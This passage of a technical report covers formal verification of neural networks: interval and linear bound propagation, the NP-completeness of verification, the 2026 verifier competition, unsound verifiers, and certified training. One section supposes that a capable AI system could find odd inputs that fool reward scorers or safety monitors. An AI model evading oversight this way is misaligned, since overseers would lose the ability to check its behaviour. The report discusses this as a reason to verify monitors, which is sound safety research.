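# Formal bounds on neural networks: what they add to AI safety and to AI capability

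## What a formal bound is, and how to tell whether it helps safety or capability

A formal bound on a neural network is a proved limit on what the network can output over a whole set of inputs, or on how likely it is to produce a given kind of output. Engineers mostly learn how a network behaves by running it on examples. These tests cover only the examples tried, and an image classifier or a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Formal verification, the field that computes these bounds, takes its aim from the older practice of proving that a program or a circuit meets its requirements. Its intended uses include vehicles, avionics and medical software, and some researchers hope it could also keep much more powerful AI systems from doing harm. However, techniques invented to make AI safer sometimes also make it more capable, which is a concern.

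### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network turns one list of numbers (such as pixels, sensor readings or codes for words) into another (such as a score for each possible label) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b called biases, and applies a simple function called the activation to each resulting number. Much of the theory of verification concerns one activation, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Verification treats the weights and biases set by training as fixed.

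A specification states precisely which inputs it covers and which outputs it allows. Local robustness is the most widely studied kind, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). For a picture that the network classifies correctly, the specification covers every picture within some distance ε of it, called the perturbation radius, and allows only outputs that give the same label.

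A counterexample is an input that the specification covers and for which the network gives a forbidden output. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample or a proof that none exists, though it may run out of time and return "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a specification that fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Most verifiers compute sound bounds, which are limits that the true value provably never crosses. A certificate is a sound bound tight enough to settle the specification.

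Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, because anyone can run the network on the input and check the output. When two tools disagree, the organisers of the annual verification competition therefore require the tool that reports a violation to produce an input that causes it. However, verification algorithms generally reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample to a slightly loosened version of it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs and ran every counterexample through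 the same reference software. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its result could not count against a tool that had reported a proof. The reference software also rounds, so for inputs extremely close to the boundary the answer still depends on how one runs the network.

### Interval arithmetic and a worked example

The simplest way to get a sound bound is to give each input a range and work out a range for everything computed from it. To find the highest value a neuron can reach, take the upper limit of each input that has a positive weight and the lower limit of each input that has a negative one. For the lowest value, do the reverse. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. If the inputs lie between l and u, the outputs of the linear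 part of the layer lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The ReLU is even easier to bound. If y lies in [l, u], then ReLU(y) lies in [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the two rules layer by layer bounds the network's output. This is the most basic form of bound propagation, and it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

The trouble is that the limits can be loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute

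y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The interval rule gives the exact range [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂. Suppose the next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. The interval rule adds the limits and puts z in [−4, 4]. But z cannot reach 4, because y₁ equals 2 only when x₂ is 1, and y₂ equals 2 only when x₂ is −1. The interval rule does not account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same x₂. If y₁ and y₂ are instead kept as linear expressions in the original inputs, x₂ cancels, leaving z = 2x₁ and the exact range [−2, 2].

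Both answers are sound, and the difference between them matters only when there is a specification to prove. If the specification requires z ≤ 3, the linear expressions give a certificate, while the intervals give "unknown" even though the specification holds. If it requires z ≤ 1, no method can prove it, because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is a counterexample with z = 2.

Activations make the range harder to bound. If a ReLU is applied to each of y₁ and y₂ before adding them, the true range of the sum is now [0, 2], while intervals give [0, 4]. Because a ReLU has a kink, a linear method has to replace it with straight lines above and below, and the usual choice of lines gives [0, 3]. Splitting the problem by the signs of y₁ and y₂ closes the remaining gap. In each of the four cases, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the sum is linear, and its maximum over all four cases is exactly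 2.

Interval bounds also become increasingly loose as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they split a verifier across two graphics processors and had to replace some of its intermediate linear bounds with intervals. On benchmark networks with layers 256 neurons wide, the final bounds differed from the original verifier's by less than a ten-millionth for the two-layer network, up to 5.64 for the four-layer one, and up to 792 for the six-layer one. All the bounds remained sound, but those off by 792 would be unlikely to certify much.

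### How hard exact verification is

The toy network with two ReLUs needed four cases, and a network with n ReLUs may need 2ⁿ. There is good reason to think no method avoids this kind of growth altogether, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows an algorithm that quickly solves every instance of any of them.

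Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result along with their verifier, Reluplex. There was little reason to doubt it, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The original argument for membership in NP used the counterexample itself as the evidence, without accounting for the fact that a real number can need arbitrarily many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve.

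The argument for hardness translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. In 3SAT one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. Small groups of neurons play the parts of NOT, OR and AND, so that a suitable input to the network is a solution to the puzzle. Inputs to a network can be any real numbers, however, so the construction needs a component that forces them to be 0 or 1. The component that Katz and colleagues used did not do this. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

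z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero when x is 0 or 1 and at no other value.

Simplifying the network's shape does not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons, because a long enough chain of narrow layers can simulate a computing machine step by step. Limiting the number of ReLUs does help. For any fixed limit, Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

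These results concern the worst case, and they rest on networks built to encode logic puzzles. A network trained to recognise road signs may or may not be much easier to verify, and only experiments can settle which. NP-completeness doesn't rule out a fast, sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", and interval arithmetic is fast on every network. But we can't expect a verifier to be sound, complete and fast on all networks. It also matters for safety that a counterexample always has a short description, while a proof that none exists may have to be enormously long for some networks, assuming the widely held conjecture that the complexity classes NP and coNP differ.

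### Four strengths of claim

Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so researchers have turned to weaker kinds of assurance, which are easy to confuse with one another. The network z = 2x₁ from the example shows how they differ. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are drawn at random from [−1, 1], and we worry that z might exceed 2.

A deterministic bound settles the matter. The linear expressions prove that z ≤ 2 for every input, random or not, so the probability of the bad event is zero. (This holds in exact arithmetic, and only if the verifier has no bugs.)

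A statistical guarantee rests on random samples. If a thousand randomly drawn inputs produce no value above 2, a standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the probability of a value above 2 is below 0.3 percent. This theorem applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. An attacker who searches for bad inputs does not draw from that distribution, and a model in use may not receive inputs from it either.

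A mechanistic estimate is calculated from the weights, without running the network on sampled inputs, and it isn't a bound because it comes without a proof. For example, one might calculate that z has mean 0 and variance 4/3, assume that it follows a bell curve, and conclude that it exceeds 2 about 4 percent of the time. The true figure is zero. For another network, the same method could give too low a figure, and nothing in the calculation would show the error. Such estimates can still be useful, especially for events so rare that no practical number of samples would include one.

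An ordinary test shows how a network behaves on the inputs someone tried. One failure proves that the network violates its specification, but a network that passes every test could still fail on an untested input.

A stronger kind of claim is not always more useful. For example, "the probability of harm is at most 1" is a deterministic bound, but it is worthless because it is true of every system.

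### Whether a bound helps safety

A certificate guarantees only the property in its specification, and only for the inputs the specification covers. Suppose a verifier proves that a network for reading handwritten digits gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. The proof may be valid and still have no bearing on whether an advanced AI system will do something terrible. To be relevant to that, the property has to concern how a capable model behaves, such as whether it gives out instructions for making a weapon or acts outside its permissions. The inputs also have to include the situations where the harm would occur.

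Robustness proofs might matter for safety indirectly. A post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, notes that future AI systems may pursue goals that other networks score, and that monitoring systems may be networks too. A capable system could then find odd inputs that earn a high score or evade the monitor without doing what people wanted. If so, it is the scorer or the monitor that needs the proof. The post also reports the criticism that most robustness research studies particular small changes to images and neglects unforeseen attacks and large distortions. That criticism applies especially to proofs, because a robustness certificate doesn't cover any change larger than its perturbation radius.

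### Whether it raises capability

A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure by improving safety alone or by making the model better at everything. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls the increase in general capability in the second case a capability externality. General capability here means such things as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider capability bad in itself, but they argue that its net effect on safety is unclear, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents and can also do more damage. They add that plenty of other people are already working on capability.

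They recommend that researchers measure how far a method improves its safety goal and how far it moves indicators of general capability, such as accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet or reward in Atari games. A method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability. They also propose a more cautious standard, under which a method should have almost no effect on capability. A method that brings a large gain in safety and a small one in capability passes the first standard but fails the second, and it may well be a better use of a researcher's time than a method with a tiny benefit and no side effects. The main argument for the stricter standard is that researchers have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that the tradeoff is a good one.

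In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical check on safety benchmarks. They took the scores of dozens of language models on a dozen capability benchmarks and found the single direction along which the models differ most (the first principal component). This direction accounts for about 71 percent of the variance among the chat models, and a model's position along it is its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, and they regard anything under 40 percent as low. Many benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety were above that threshold. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2 percent. They use the term "safetywashing" for passing off capability gains as safety progress.

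One measure of robustness rose with ordinary accuracy and another fell. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that fool classifiers, had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Resistance to small perturbations that an attacker computes from the network's gradients had a correlation of −41.8 percent across 63 image models, so the more accurate models tended to be less robust. This second measure is the closest in the study to what a robustness certificate covers. In the *Pragmatic AI Safety* post, Hendrycks and others likewise observe that training against such attacks sharply reduces ordinary accuracy on images.

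That's encouraging for formal bounds, but the evidence is indirect, because the study tested models with attacks and proved nothing about them. Work with proofs usually reports certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose label provably stays the same within the perturbation radius. A better classifier can therefore raise the figure without being any more robust. Mixing accuracy into a measure can matter a lot, as Ren and colleagues found when they studied calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In language models, the Brier score, a common measure that combines calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration alone.

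A deeper limitation is that the correlation test only measures which properties have tended to appear together in existing models, so it can't predict what a new technique will do once other people have it. There seem to be at least three ways that work on formal bounds could raise capability, and the test is relevant to only one.

A bound might improve capability most directly by leading to a training method that gives higher accuracy, or the same accuracy for less computation. One can measure this by training one model with the method and another without it. So far, some techniques have instead passed from training to verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a verifier across processors using techniques from the training of large models.

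A certificate might widen deployment by persuading a regulator or a customer to accept a network they would otherwise have refused. The model is no more intelligent than before and scores no higher on benchmarks, but more people use it and its maker earns more money to spend on the next one. Whether this counts as a capability gain depends on the definition of capability. *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes what a system can do from how well people can get what they want by using it. Under the second definition, nearly all successful safety work raises capability, since people generally want systems that don't cause catastrophes. That definition seems too broad for choosing between methods. Deployment does affect later research, but slowly, and this effect deserves less weight than a direct improvement in training.

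The third route is insight. Proving something about a network may require understanding how it works, and other researchers can use that understanding to design better networks. This route is the hardest to judge in advance because the gain appears in someone else's paper, perhaps years later. *Pragmatic AI Safety* surveyed research on making networks transparent and found no effect on capability research, though it said that broader work on understanding models, such as the study of how performance grows with scale, could have one. That finding is weak evidence because transparency research had not yet explained very much.

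One argument against preferring safety methods that have no use in building or selling AI is that nobody would adopt them, because a developer who accepts a large extra cost for safety loses out to one who does not. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) objects that people apply this argument too freely. Capability has many parts, and constraining one of them may be exactly what makes a system worth paying for, as happened when developers trained language models to follow instructions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* objects instead that developers can reserve the expensive treatment for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a safer system costs twenty times as much to run and handles one task in a hundred, the total bill goes up by 19 percent.

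The reply is a fair objection to methods that make a model less accurate at everything it does, as much robustness training has done. But a bound can have practical value without adding to general capability. A proof that a flight controller stays within its limits could be very valuable to an aircraft manufacturer, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone train a better language model.

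## Verifiers that split a network into cases: what the 2026 competition shows about scale

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes fairly tight linear bounds and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds don't settle the specification. It is slower but more precise than interval arithmetic, and it avoids the exact but far too slow method of checking every combination of active and inactive neurons. A group led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops it, and it has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021. Many of its rivals combine bounds with splitting in a similar way, so its results are a good guide to how large a network anyone can verify and how much computation that takes.

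### How α,β-CROWN works

Suppose a verifier knows that the input y to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is the identity, and if u is at most 0, it outputs zero. Either way it is linear and needs no approximation. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose range includes both signs. For these, the underlying algorithm, CROWN, traps the ReLU between two lines:

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

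The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier then uses these lines to bound the output. LeCates and Wu (2026) describe how their C++ implementation does this in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. The program starts with the quantity to be bounded, such as the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. It writes this quantity as a linear expression in the last layer's neurons and works back towards the input. At a linear layer it substitutes the layer's formula, which is exact. At an unstable ReLU, to get an upper bound, it substitutes the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. The result is a linear expression in the original inputs, whose largest value over a box is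 easy to find.

Because the bound is expressed entirely in terms of the network's inputs, terms can cancel, and interval arithmetic misses these cancellations. But the lines for each neuron depend on its range, from l to u, so the program must compute the ranges first. Luna gets rough ranges from interval arithmetic, then tightens those of unstable neurons with extra backward passes that start from the middle of the network. Skipping these passes saves computation but loosens the final bound.

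The toy network from the previous section shows why the slopes matter. Its output is z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Suppose the specification requires z ≥ x₁, which happens to be true. Using the lower line with the same slope for both neurons gives

z − x₁ ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ = (2α − 1)x₁.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can fall to −1, and the verifier has to return "unknown". With α = ½ it is always zero, which proves the specification. Plain CROWN sets the slopes by a rule of thumb. The newer version, α-CROWN, computes how the bound changes with each slope and moves the slopes in the direction that improves it, much as training adjusts weights. This search may miss the best slopes, but every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

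No choice of slopes will prove z ≤ 2 for this network, because both neurons use their upper lines, which give z ≤ x₁ + 2 and so a bound of 3 again. Branch and bound instead splits on one unstable neuron at a time, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU contributes nothing, and the upper line for the second gives z ≤ 2. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the bound is still 3, so the program splits on the second neuron as well, and both new cases give z ≤ 2. The proof takes three cases instead of four. With thousands of unstable neurons, whether a proof finishes depends on such savings.

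Each case also comes with a constraint, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which an ordinary backward pass ignores. Suppose the expression left to bound in that case were 2x₁ + x₂. Over the whole box it can reach 3. But for any β ≥ 0, the quantity −β(x₁ + x₂) is never negative in this case, so adding it cannot lower the expression:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

With β = 1 the right-hand side is x₁, which is at most 1, the true maximum. The β in the verifier's name refers to these multipliers, which the program tunes together with the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin regard this as the key innovation because it avoids solving a separate linear program for every case.

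Closed cases can also help with the ones still open. Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample has neurons 5 and 9 both on. If s₅ and s₉ equal 1 when those neurons are on and 0 when they are off, every counterexample must satisfy s₅ + s₉ ≤ 1. Such an inequality, called a cutting plane, tightens the bounds elsewhere in the search. α,β-CROWN derives cutting planes from its own search tree. NeuralSAT, a rival verifier from George Mason University, uses a related idea from programs that solve logic puzzles. It records combinations of neuron states that cannot occur, so it never explores them again.

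The method suits graphics processors (GPUs) because nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication. Each case requires the same calculation with a few numbers changed, so the program can bound many cases together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin put the limit at hundreds of thousands of open cases in a single pass. An exact solver for linear programs gains much less from GPUs because it goes through a long series of dependent steps for each case.

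### What relaxing one neuron at a time cannot do

No other choice of upper line would have lowered the bound of 3. When y lies in [−2, 2], the upper line is y/2 + 1. It touches the ReLU at both ends of the range, so no convex region that contains the ReLU's graph can have a lower top edge. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but their convex regions allow 1.5 each, which makes the sum 3. Any method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region therefore cannot prove a bound below 3, however long it runs, although the true maximum is 2.

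Researchers call this the convex relaxation barrier. Better slopes can still help in a deep network, because they narrow the ranges of neurons in later layers. But once those ranges are fixed, a verifier can get past the barrier only by considering several neurons together, as cutting planes do, or by splitting into cases.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built for the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how much splitting matters. It searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 544 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. This gap somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some benchmarks had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled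 149 of 150 instances, leaving only one that splitting could help with.

### The design and results of the 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, which entrants chose by vote. They contained 467 networks and 3,373 instances, where an instance is one network with one specification and a time limit. An extended track had six more benchmarks. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most entrants picked a machine with a single GPU and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The time limits for the main track added up to 132 hours per tool, so the results show what one modest machine can do in under a week.

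A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. "Unknown" and running out of time scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. As a result, a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080, and the maximum total is 2,400. These are the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the first five tools and for SuperSimple:

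| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The top of the ranking was similar in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. For that edition, the α,β-CROWN team had added a way to discard parts of a case that provably contain no counterexample. The team found that this method could cut running time by more than half on proofs that a neural controller is stable.

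In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, or 94 percent of the total. That share depends heavily on what people chose to submit, so it doesn't show that the field has nearly solved its problem. Almost a third of the instances came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without that benchmark, its share falls to 91 percent. In 37 percent of the instances it settled, the verifier found a counterexample, which shows that the network violates its specification.

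The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances, vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limits averaged 20 minutes per instance. The specifications ranged from letting a single pixel change to letting all 150,528 input values change (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Ladner and colleagues give only this range, not how many values could change in each instance or by how much. The results show that a verifier can handle the VGG-16 architecture, but not that VGG-16 is robust on ordinary photographs, and 18 instances would be too few to show that anyway.

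### Why parameter count misleads

One benchmark used small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, roughly two thousand times fewer than VGG-16. The benchmark's designers had made the networks shallow and narrow to keep them manageable, yet the competition's winner proved only 123 of the 200 instances. Part of the reason is that the designers had also removed the images that a basic version of CROWN could verify easily. But several other things affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of weights.

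One factor is the number of inputs that can vary. One benchmark in the competition had networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its instances. With two inputs, a verifier can cut the input square into smaller squares until the bounds on each are tight, and the size of the network then mainly affects how long each bound takes to compute. Cutting up a space of 150,528 dimensions this way is impossible, because halving every side just once would create 2^150,528 pieces.

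The perturbation radius matters because a larger radius widens the range of every neuron, so more ranges include zero and more neurons are unstable. In a benchmark of indoor scenes, the winner settled 99 of 100 instances on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the specifications covered only camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for such small movements provides little assurance for a robot driving through a room, and a more useful radius could make the same network much harder to verify.

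Training also affects how many neurons are unstable, and some methods train networks to be easier to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University did the opposite in their Relusplitter benchmark, rewriting existing networks so that some stable neurons become unstable. Each new network computes the same function and obeys the same specification as the original, but the proof is harder. The two leading tools still settled all 120 instances, while NNV settled fewer than half.

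So the size of network that formal verification can handle depends on the inputs, the radius and the training method. A single large verified network does not by itself show that proofs are catching up with modern AI. The number of cases that the bounds leave open would be a better measure of difficulty, but nobody can determine it from a network's description alone.

### Memory and several processors

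The weights of VGG-16 take up only about half a gigabyte, so storing them doesn't limit a verifier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied what limits verifiers, using two GPUs with 48 gigabytes each. On a very wide network, splitting both the weights and the intermediate matrices between the GPUs cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. This method's bounds became useless on deeper networks.

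Their alternative splits only the weights. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before computing that layer, and deletes the fetched half afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent when the verifier ran CROWN without splitting into cases.

With branch and bound the advantage disappeared. The verifier keeps a separate slope for each combination of unstable neuron, quantity to be bounded and case in the current batch. For a small digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved nothing and added about 4 megabytes of overhead. A larger image classifier had 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes. (An early experiment had seemed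 to show a 27-fold advantage for the two-GPU method, until Vorobyov and Ilyushin noticed that the two versions were processing different amounts of work.)

Bounding fewer cases at a time reduces the memory needed. For the digit classifier, a batch of 512 cases needed 212 megabytes, compared with 1,537 for a batch of 4,096. But the method is fast mainly because it handles many cases at once, so smaller batches make it slower. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to spread the slopes themselves across processors. That seems right, but it would only allow larger batches, and the number of cases grows exponentially, too fast for added memory to match.

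### When a verifier is wrong

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so readers can't tell from the totals how many false proofs there were. Agate, a new tool, had the highest total, 955. Its developer attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Such errors are fairly harmless, since anyone can check a counterexample and reject it, but a false proof is much more dangerous because nothing about it looks wrong.

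In most cases the organisers don't know the right answer, so a tool that wrongly returns "proved" loses points only if a competitor finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it earns 10 points. This is a problem on the vision transformer benchmark, where a tool called ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" on all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and on one made up of ordinary image classifiers it settled 49 of 200 instances, while the winner settled 160. The designers of the transformer benchmark had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's answers on it, and they may all be correct, but it would be rash to call them a breakthrough before someone has checked the proofs.

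At least one entrant, SobolBox, didn't try to prove anything. It samples inputs, searches outward from the most extreme outputs, and returns "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. They are ordinary tests by this report's definitions, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs. On the benchmark of two-input networks, its answers matched those of the sound tools. On a set of image generators, it returned "proved" nine times, one more than any other tool, and received two penalties. NNV, which came fifth, can also use a statistical guarantee for networks too large for its exact methods.

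Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, so a verifier with a bug may "prove" a specification that is known to be false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 instances and vibecheck in 39, while no other tool found more than 14. NeuralSAT received eight penalties here, all on instances where another tool had found a valid counterexample. It received another 86 on the sentence classifiers, and without its penalties it would have finished third. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, received its only penalty on a SoundnessBench instance that no other tool settled. A proof is penalized only when another tool finds a counterexample, so α,β-CROWN had probably submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

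Another benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, by much the same method as the proof that network verification is NP-complete. The answers are known in advance, and half the puzzles have a solution. Four tools settled all 100 correctly, and α,β-CROWN typically needed about a second for each. The correct answers are reassuring about the tools' soundness, and the speed shows that an NP-complete problem can be easy at modest sizes, in this case at most 100 variables.

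Because of rounding, even a verifier without bugs can report a property as proved when it is false. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading tools, computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so it is sound only up to rounding error. If the computed bound meets the specification by a tiny margin, the true bound might not meet it. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. That makes the verifier's calculation trustworthy, but the network in use also rounds, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. An engineer can't assume that every customer will run the same program, even though the competition can settle on one for reference. A certificate with a comfortable margin should hold despite these differences, so a verifier ought to report the margin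 with each "proved" result.

Researchers could remove the need to trust the verifier by having it write out a proof for a much simpler program to check. For branch and bound, the proof could contain the tree of splits and the slopes and multipliers used in each final case. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every possibility and recompute one bound for each. It wouldn't have to search or optimise, because any slopes between 0 and 1 and any multipliers of at least 0 give a sound bound. It could also use exact arithmetic, which would rule out errors from the verifier's rounding but not from the deployed network's. The drawback is length, since a million cases require a million checks. Ladner and colleagues cite several recent papers on producing proofs, including one by NeuralSAT's developers, and name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, "proved"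 means that a tool reported the property as proved and no competing tool returned a contradictory result.

ACT includes a less demanding safeguard, which runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results fall within the computed bounds. A result outside them reveals a bug, but the bounds can still be wrong even if every sampled result falls inside. ACT's ten penalties suggest that the safeguard misses some errors.

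### A verifier written mostly by a language model

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on a series of papers that began in 2018 and has had many contributors. Vibecheck settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. More than half of the difference in score came from one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck found 22.

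Most of vibecheck's techniques were already known, including linear bounds, optimised slopes and exact integer programming. Its developers describe its GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new". The coding model also had expert direction from Bak, who has built verifiers for years and whose earlier tool, nnenum, won the competition in 2020. An updated nnenum from the same laboratory entered in 2026 and came eleventh, with 58 penalties. So expertise alone doesn't explain vibecheck's result, and the coding model must have contributed a great deal.

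Writing a verifier is a good task for a coding model because the model can test its work against public benchmarks from earlier years and the public code of α,β-CROWN, and anyone can confirm a counterexample in seconds. False proofs are harder to catch. The absence of penalties is good evidence that vibecheck is sound, and it also came first on SoundnessBench, but neither result rules out an error that no competitor exposed. Independently checkable proofs become more important if models are going to write verifiers faster than people can read the code.

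In this case, progress in AI capability helped verification, but there is little sign so far that verification helps capability. Running a verifier doesn't change a network's weights, so it doesn't make the network more accurate or cheaper to train. Verification is more likely to affect deployment. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, hoping to bring verification research closer to what aviation authorities need before they approve such software.

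## Training image classifiers so that their robustness can be proved

Verifiers work on finished networks, and they can prove very little about most of them, even those that withstand attacks well. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. During training, an attack perturbed each image to fool the network, a method called adversarial training. When attackers could change every pixel value by up to 2/255, the classifier still labelled 73 percent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. But a verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images. For a second network of the same design, trained to make its robustness easier to prove, the figure was 64.4 percent.

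Certified training chooses a network's weights so that a later proof of robustness is likely to succeed. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a perturbation radius of 2/255 lets each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to two brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice.

### Training on interval bounds

Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low score. To make a network robust, one would like to lower the largest loss anywhere within the perturbation radius. Computing that worst case exactly is as hard as verification, but it is easy to bracket. An attack finds one bad image, and the loss there can't exceed the worst case. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit on each margin, meaning the score of the right label minus the score of another label, and the loss computed from those limits can't be less than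 the worst case. So

attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ interval loss.

Suppose there are only two labels and the loss at margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The smallest margin within the radius is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The attack finds an image with margin 1.2, which gives 0.26, and the intervals prove only that the margin is at least −0.5, which gives 0.97. If training pushes the interval loss below ln 2, about 0.69, the lower limit on the margin becomes positive, which certifies that every image within the radius is classified correctly.

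Interval bounds can be too loose to be useful on a deep network, but training the network on them changes its weights until the bounds are no longer loose. If every input to a layer can vary by r in either direction, an output can vary by r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The interval loss therefore penalises large weights, even those whose effects would cancel. This makes the network easier to bound but leaves it less freedom to fit the data.

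Applying the full radius from the start makes training unstable. The usual schedule begins with ordinary training and then raises the radius gradually from zero. With the original interval method, this schedule took hundreds of passes through the data. Later work shortened it with better starting weights and normalisation layers.

### Why looser bounds train better

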